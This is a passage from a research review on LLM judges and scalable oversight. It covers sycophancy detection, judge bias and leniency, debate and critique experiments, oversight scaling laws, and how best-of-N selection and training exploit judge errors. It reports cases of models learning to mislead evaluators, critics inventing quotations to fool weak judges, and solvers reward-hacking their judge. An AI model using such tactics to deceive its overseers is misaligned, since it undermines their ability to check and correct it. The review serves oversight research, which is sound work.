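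A paired test also misses some sycophancy. A model that praises every business plan will give matching answers whether or not the user seems attached to the plan. An auditor who has a stored conversation but no access to the model that produced it cannot run the test. For other kinds of dishonesty, the neutral version has to remove whatever gives the model a reason to mislead, and the developer may not know what that is.

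The four experiments gave their judges very different amounts of information:

| Experiment | What the judge saw besides the response | Judge | Correct on sycophantic or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Nothing | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The question and notes on the user's beliefs | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 78% |
| Petrov and colleagues | The false theorem and the true one | GPT-5-mini, five votes | 98% |
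| Islam and colleagues | The question, the correct answer, the user's claim and the unpressured answer | Panel of three | 97% |

Judges were more accurate when they saw the truth, as expected if missing information is the main difficulty. But the judges, tasks and sources of labels also differed between experiments, so the table can't show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to information. The two most accurate judges also had the clearest cases, since their experiments used questions with definite answers.

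### Judges of different capability

A few of these experiments compared several judges on the same responses. Petrov and colleagues tested six set-ups on their 240 labelled responses, taking the majority of five votes each time. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels 95% of the time with medium reasoning effort, 89% with low effort and 91% with minimal effort. Two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both reached 92%, as did GPT-4.1-mini. Differences of two or three points could be due to chance with 240 responses. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Grok 4 Fast, which was less accurate on the four groups (88%), changed the measured sycophancy of four models by at most 0.4 points. Extra capability seems to add little when the judge can see which theorem is true.

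The choice of judge mattered more in Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, where cases depend on tone and emphasis. In a preliminary comparison, six candidate judges gave exactly the same score as people in 36% (DeepSeek-R1) to 58% (Kimi-K2-Thinking) of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 54%, was not clearly better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, at 56%.

Judges can also differ widely when they have all the relevant information. In one study, three judges saw the same paired answers, but Gemini 3 Flash found sycophantic reasoning in 70% of GPT-5.4 Mini's responses, while the other two averaged 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 31% for Gemini 3 Flash and 46% for the others. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models in the study that gave in to users least often, so resisting pressure and recognising when another model has given in appear to be different skills.

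None of these experiments varies both the judge's capability and the subtlety of the dishonesty. Each uses roughly one kind of case and gives every judge the same information. A test could vary both by taking a fixed set of questions and preparing an openly flattering answer, a plausible but false one, and an accurate but selective one for each. Judges of widely different capability would then grade all the answers, with and without the context. The solver model suggests that capability should matter most for plausible falsehoods when the judge has no answer key, and much less when it has one. The model makes no clear prediction for selective answers, where a judge may know the missing fact but not think to look for it. The judges that Son and colleagues tested had similar trouble noticing which fact to check.

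### Judges' own sycophancy

Language models trained to please users may also be sycophantic when they act as judges. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked why models that seem to be competent judges give in so easily in conversation. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model. In one condition, a user presented the conflicting answer as an objection. In the other, the model saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one. They selected the pairs so that the model's original answer was correct about half the time.

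The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came from a user, and also when it included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formally worded criticism, despite containing little or no argument. Giving in was sometimes right, since about half of the original answers were wrong, but who raises an objection should not change which answer is correct.

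A developer who wants a model to settle a disagreement should therefore present the two answers side by side instead of arguing with the model about its first verdict. The finding may also matter for detecting sycophancy, because a judge has to read the user's insistence to see that the judged model gave in to it, and that insistence might persuade the judge too. Kim and Khashabi did not test this, because their models only chose answers and did not check another model's for sycophancy.

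There is some evidence that what other people say in a transcript affects judges. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models answer questions again after reading the opinions of six supposed peers. Six judges then rated the same final answers, once without the peers' opinions and once with them. Seeing the opinions changed the ratings in different directions for different judges, so the peers' influence on the answering model looked larger with some judges and smaller with others.

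The judges again did better when given the correct answer. They rated answers known to be correct 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases with it and 73.3% without it. Guerra and colleagues recommend rating each answer with and without the surrounding discussion. To detect sycophancy, a judge could grade the answer's correctness before seeing the user's opinion, then read the conversation to decide whether the model gave in.

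Judges may also favour whoever appears to be speaking to them. Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested this in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, using arguments between Wikipedia editors that end in a personal attack. They asked four LLM judges which editor's behaviour was more problematic and which editor had made the attack. In one version, every editor had a username. In another, the messages were the same but the attacker was named "Me", as if the attacker had submitted the conversation. The table shows how often the judges picked the attacker when they could see the attack.

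| Judge | More problematic: username | More problematic: "Me" | Made the attack: username | Made the attack: "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 43% | 76% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 45% | 76% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 57% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 76% | 86% | 87% |

On average, changing the name reduced blame for the attacker by 8 points, and by 10 points when the researchers removed the attack from the conversation. The effect remained even when the judge had separately identified that an attack took place.

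Four judges from four developers are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of training. GPT-4.1-mini was the most accurate judge and changed least, which might mean that capability protects against this bias. But Mistral-7B also changed little, and it was no more accurate than the two judges that changed most.

Some models may avoid the "Me" label because it is an odd answer, rather than out of sycophancy. The judge had to choose from a list of usernames and "Me", and a model that answers "Me" could seem to be accusing itself. The judges' answers barely changed when the question was simply whether there had been an attack, with only "yes" and "no" as options. This fits either explanation, but an option such as "the person who submitted this conversation" would help to separate them.

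A judge can be too agreeable even when there is no user to please. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by secondary-school students, and had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a judge's balanced accuracy would be about 0.6. Weaker judges were lenient in the same way with olympiad proofs. A lenient judge is likely to miss sycophancy when its only sign is a mistake in the answer.

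A model's general ranking poorly predicted how well it rejected bad feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's web page, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). The page describes this as a failure to judge well, although Gemini's balanced accuracy of 0.69 is higher than a typical judge's in the study. Some other highly rated models approved nearly everything.

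Because the judges erred mostly in one direction, a majority vote reduced the largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6 to 14.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges object, reduced it to 2.8 points. For example, if each judge independently objected to 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, at least eight of the 14 would object to only 1% of the invalid feedback, while at least four would object to 48% of it and to 0.2% of the valid feedback. Real judges share many of their errors, so the threshold of four may not suit another task. Jain and colleagues also describe a correction that uses a small set of human labels.

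## Experiments in which debate or critique helps a weaker judge

A lenient judge might reject more wrong answers if another model pointed out the mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly through consultancy and debate, two set-ups in which a strong model argues before a weaker judge.

### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, researchers assign a strong model, the consultant, one of two possible answers to argue for. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks a question, and the consultant replies. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge chooses an answer. Researchers run each question twice, once for each answer, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time.

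In a debate, two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers, usually for three rounds. They write at the same time in each round, so each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The judge then reads the whole transcript and chooses an answer.

Suppose a consultant has to defend $295 as the bookshop total and writes "100 + 90 + 90 = 295". The judge can see the working, but the consultant has no reason to point out the flaw in it. In a debate, the opponent can reply that 90 + 90 is 180, and that adding 100 gives 280. The judge then only has to check one addition instead of solving the whole problem. Debate is useful if false arguments are easier to expose than to defend, as Irving and colleagues assumed when they proposed the method in 2018.

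Models don't normally argue for assigned answers, so researchers also use "open" versions. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it.

### Results from 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer from two options.

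| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the LLM judge was too easy for a consultant to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believed every consultant would be right half the time, so consultancy was a weak baseline. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge. Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and training consultants brought no such gain.

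The larger problem is that the judges could not read the story, so debate may have helped them by supplying quotations rather than by exposing bad reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added questions in mathematics, logic and science for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged.

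Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. When a text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, but giving them the text helped more.

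Kenton and colleagues read 12 transcripts of logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge couldn't tell that the objection was valid.

The open versions produced a clearer difference. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen wrongly. Harder questions can't explain this difference, because in both set-ups the model defended the answer it would have given by itself. The cases where the model chose wrongly matter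 more for supervision, since a weaker judge is of little use if it only agrees with a stronger model.

### When a critic gives the judge an advantage

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge that sees the whole problem. In their version, a model called the proposer writes a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and agrees or disagrees. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

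The tasks were 976 programming-competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers measured judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 penalises a judge that calls every solution correct. Such a judge would score only 0.378 if 60.8% of the solutions were correct.

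The table gives each model's solve rate in brackets and the gain in macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
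| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

Only the first three of the five gains are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The range is therefore about 7 to 16 points.

Neither the gap in solve rates between debater and judge nor the judge's own solve rate predicts which pairings benefit. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each had a solve rate about 9 percentage points higher than its judge's, but only the Qwen judge improved. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its problems and gained almost nothing.

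In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. When critics erred, they mostly failed to object to a wrong solution, so they seldom talked a judge out of a correct one. Critics could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

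Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic offers a "usable advantage", which has two parts. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point. Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that didn't help when the critic and the judge were equally good at checking.

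The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own derivation. The three judges that benefited showed such signs in 88% to 100% of these transcripts, with or without a critic. The rate was lower with a critic for gpt-oss-20B, which fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B, which fell from 67% to 53%.

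Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On programming, judges who heard a second consultant still did worse than judges who heard a debate, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. A developer who wants one verdict per answer could therefore ask for a single critique instead of a full debate.

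Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can only support a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether each matters separately. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so both conditions may only be signs of general capability. A developer can still check for both conditions in advance, using questions with known answers.

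### Checking the critic or copying it

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), the same researchers added three sets of competition mathematics problems and reported the macro-F1 for every format.

| Task | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
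| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The paper counts five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, including gpt-oss-20B in mathematics. But gpt-oss-20B judged mathematics just as well when it saw only the solution, so debate only restored the accuracy it had lost by listening to the consultant. Debate clearly helped in four pairings compared with showing the judge the solution alone.

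Gemini 3 Flash solves 12.5% of the puzzles. Under the solver model, which assumes that a judge guesses on any puzzle it can't solve, its balanced accuracy would be at most about 0.56. It judged far better than that even without a critic. Testing a proposed rule against the example grids is much easier than finding the rule, just as checking a factorization is much easier than finding one.

Other figures in the update suggest the judges did less checking than it appeared from the transcripts. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Some drop is natural, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judges are probably mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, although they were prompted to examine both sides. In the original experiment, the successful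 judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's, which copying would also produce.

If a judge mostly copies the critic, the stronger model is in effect grading itself. That may be fine when the critic is honest, and dropping the judge could even be cheaper. But such a judge would be a poor safeguard against a deceptive critic.

A commenter on the update made this point, calling the set-up a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate because the critic is free to agree. The commenter also questioned macro-F1, which can favour debate just because debate makes a judge less inclined to accept everything. Elasky and colleagues answered with other measures. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the three original successes, so the choice of measure does not explain those gains. Another commenter noted that the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they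 might understand each other unusually well or miss the same errors.

### Critics that are rewarded for winning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The solver's reward rose with how often a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solution, and the critic's rose with how often the judge rejected it. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, whose verdicts became steadily less accurate. Adding the critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer.

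This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the ordinary judge.

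This result probably explains why later speeches added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Their critics were not rewarded for bluffing, so rebuttals had little to correct. A rebuttal should matter more when the critic may be lying and the judge is too weak to notice.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found mixed effects in a smaller experiment with 28 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each question, and the researchers simulated training by favouring the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, this favoured persuasive wrong solutions when the judge saw only the solution, but not when it also saw a critique. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, although the experiment was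 too small to rule out a modest one.

Improving the judge's accuracy may also help training less than it seems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Most debate experiments test only a few combinations of judge and debater. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how success changes with the gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger opponent that tries to defeat the oversight. Each model has one Elo rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H. The formula for the overseer's chance of winning is the Bradley–Terry one on a different scale:

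P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

A model's rating in one game is different from its general ability. For general ability, g, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assume that skill in a game depends on general ability as follows:

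- game rating = E₁, if g is at most g₁
- game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- game rating = E₂, if g is at least g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly, so small improvements make no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. In between, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the game rating. For example, if α is 0.5 for the overseer, 400 more points of general ability add 200 points to its game rating. Its win rate against a previously equal opponent would rise from 50% to 76%.

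The lower plateau resembles the results for the weakest judges in other experiments. Neither Gemma 7B nor Qwen3-4B gained anything from debates that helped stronger judges, perhaps because they were too weak to use the arguments.

Engels and colleagues studied debate alongside a party game about finding a hidden adversary, a search for deliberate flaws in code, and a role-played scenario in which a monitor tries to keep an AI system contained. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. On three of four question sets, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about level, so more capable debaters did not make the judge's task harder. In the code game, by contrast, opponents' ratings rose faster than overseers'.

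The researchers used these trends to estimate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. Each added step narrows the gaps between overseers and the models they oversee, but it also adds another chance of failure, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game.

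For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the containment scenario. The rate also depends on the slopes and on how much the game favours either side, so a 400-point gap does not always mean a 9% chance of success.

Debate's much higher success rate, 51.7%, is misleading because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random overseer almost never wins the other games. Debate's rate is therefore barely better than chance. It is also an extrapolation from straight lines fitted to the results of single games, not a measurement of nested oversight. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect how much people like a model's style, and the debates used models from early 2025 or before. The different slopes are more informative than the exact success rates.

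### From verifiable to open-ended questions

Researchers mostly study debate on questions with known answers because they need those answers to measure the judge's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment gives another reason: a method that fails on these questions will almost certainly fail on ones that are harder to verify. Success on them is weaker evidence that a method will work on the harder ones. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to tasks such as designing experiments, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when there is no objective answer.

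How much a critique helps depends largely on whether the judge can check the objection. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program on that input. But when the objection is that an experiment ignores an important alternative explanation, the judge has to decide whether the explanation is plausible and how much it matters. That question is narrower than whether the experiment is sound, but the judge may be no better at answering it.

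Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) state in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that when a single model defends a claim, the reviewer needs checks that each have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. For example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, a reviewer who checks one requirement at random will find a violation with probability at least 1/J. Passing many such checks is therefore evidence that the schedule meets all J requirements.

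Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one. The reviewer would need about 300 random checks, allowing repeats, to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. An honest critic could name the broken requirement, and the reviewer would need only one check. But for a research proposal, nobody can list all the requirements or say how likely a given question is to reveal a flaw, so both random checking and critique depend on the reviewer's own judgment.

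Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to such questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each statement is true or false, but a judge can't check it by calculation or by running a program. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both the true and the false statement, and judges chose between them before and after reading the debate.

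The researchers recruited human judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left a separate group at about 50%. This is evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above guessing.

The results for LLM judges without any instructions about what to believe were mixed:

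| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges were weaker than the debater on general benchmarks but not weak for this task. They could already answer most of the questions, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. Gemma could answer fewer, and the debate seems to have lowered its accuracy to chance. Unlike the critics used by Elasky and colleagues, one debater always had to defend a false answer, and a small judge may have been unable to tell which one.

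The human judges' improvement may also depend on debaters not deliberately exploiting human weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about stories, and some of the debaters' arguments exploited common biases. Judges who relied on physical or other concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the groups were small and the stories differed in difficulty. But the biases influenced judges regardless of the kind of evidence or reasoning they relied on.

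## Training and selecting models with a weaker judge's verdicts

Developers often use a judge's verdicts to pick the best of several answers or to train a model. A judge that is accurate on average can work poorly for either purpose, because both uses favor the answers it scores highest, including those it overrates.

### Why selection finds the judge's mistakes

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct, 45% contain an obvious error and 5% contain a convincing one. The judge gives correct answers a 9, obvious errors a 3 and convincing errors a 10. Its AUC is 0.9, because a correct answer outscores nine out of ten wrong ones. The judge picks a correct answer if the N answers include at least one correct answer and no convincing error. The probability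 of this is

0.95^N − 0.45^N

| Number of answers (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is correct | 50% | 77% | 44% | 4% |

Choosing from a few extra answers improves accuracy, but a set of 64 nearly always contains a convincing error, which the judge scores above the correct answers. If the judge gave convincing errors the same 9 it gives correct answers, and the developer chose at random among tied answers, accuracy would level off at about 91% instead of falling. Selection does the most damage when the wrong answers a judge overrates most score higher than correct ones.

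Training can go wrong even with a judge that only labels answers right or wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, all the convincing errors and none of the obvious ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.85. A developer trains the model to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions, then repeats the process. After one round, 89% of the model's answers are correct. But each round discards a fifth of the correct answers and none of the convincing errors, so the share of correct answers falls to 52% after ten rounds and 10% after twenty. Meanwhile, the share of answers that the judge accepts rises from 45% to 98%.

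Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive a milder result for the case where the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Selecting with this judge gives a fraction ρ of the improvement a perfect judge would give with the same number of answers. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the judge needs about 31 answers to match a perfect judge choosing from four. More answers always help in this case because there is no separate group of convincing errors.

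### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this correlation can be a poor guide to how well the judge picks the best of several answers to a prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

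To measure the practical effect, Landesberg uses

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, their average is about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, so its expected recovery is zero. A judge that reliably picks the second-best answer does worse than chance, because 0.70 is below the average. Across the dataset, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

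The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others, and these differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Question difficulty inflates a pooled AUC in the same way. Easy comparisons inflate the results further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

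Five judges scored a smaller sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The strongest judge was by far the best at selection. Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest, had the hardest task in one respect, because it had written three of the four answers to each prompt. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, but recovery was also low, at about 30%, on 512 mathematics problems where each answer was either correct or incorrect.

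Correcting the scores to match the reference scores on average doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. In Landesberg's test, the correction raised the judges' overall correlations by about 23% but barely changed recovery.

### What pairwise grading recovers

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 66.5% of cases. Landesberg therefore had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised both recovery figures. But when GPT-5 had scored two answers equally and their reference scores differed, it still chose the better answer 78.5% of the time.

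The advantage disappeared in a small test of choosing the best of four answers by comparing every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. GPT-5's 79.8% is far from the 21.0% in the main experiment, so these small samples can't settle which format is better. On 3,741 prompts, an incomplete set of comparisons did better than separate scores, with a recovery of 51.3% compared with 20.7%.

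Averaging five separate scores per answer is another way to break ties. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Noise evidently settled most of the ties that averaging broke.

### Real judges under more selection

Reddy M and Karmakar tested how selection changes with the number of candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 programs for each of a set of short Python problems. Haiku and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the programs without running them, and the researchers ran each problem's tests to see which ones worked.

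When Haiku chose between two programs, its choices scored 83.5% as high on the tests as the best ones available, compared with 72.9% when it chose among 32. Sonnet's percentage fell only from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. With more programs to choose from, Haiku's choices fell further short of the best available, but they didn't necessarily get worse, because the best of 32 programs is usually better than the best of two. Haiku was also grading its own programs, so its larger drop may reflect a tendency to miss the same mistakes it makes when writing programs, as well as its lower capability.

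The researchers also told a model to write subtly faulty programs that would fool the judge. Most of these programs turned out to be correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate deception. Programs written without this instruction were more misleading. On 13% of the problems where the programs varied in quality, at least one of the 32 programs received a score of 0.8 or more from Haiku but 0.2 or less on the tests.

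### Evaluators after training

Training can make such errors more common, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed for human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but better at convincing the evaluators, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18.3 points in programming.

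These evaluators were people short of time, so the figures don't apply to LLM judges, but later work found the same kind of problem with automated evaluators. In their work on debate training, Kenton and colleagues found that a solver trained against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite learned to exploit it. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed reward model, and its reward rose while its true score, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with test results for 10% of the outputs, the final true score was six times as high as with the fixed one. Updating it with the same number of verdicts from an LLM judge instead worked less well.

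### How long a trained judge stays accurate

A judge may need updating even if no model is trained to exploit it, because newer models write different answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three small models as judges on competition mathematics. One version of each learned from the answers of older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and another from the answers of newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and a wrong answer from the same model. The sets from older and newer models used the same questions, so differences in the questions can't explain the results.

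The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer in both presentation orders; random guessing would score 25%. These judges were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad verdicts.

| Judge | Answers tested | No judge training | Trained on weak models' answers | Trained on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 30.8% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
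| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 33.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

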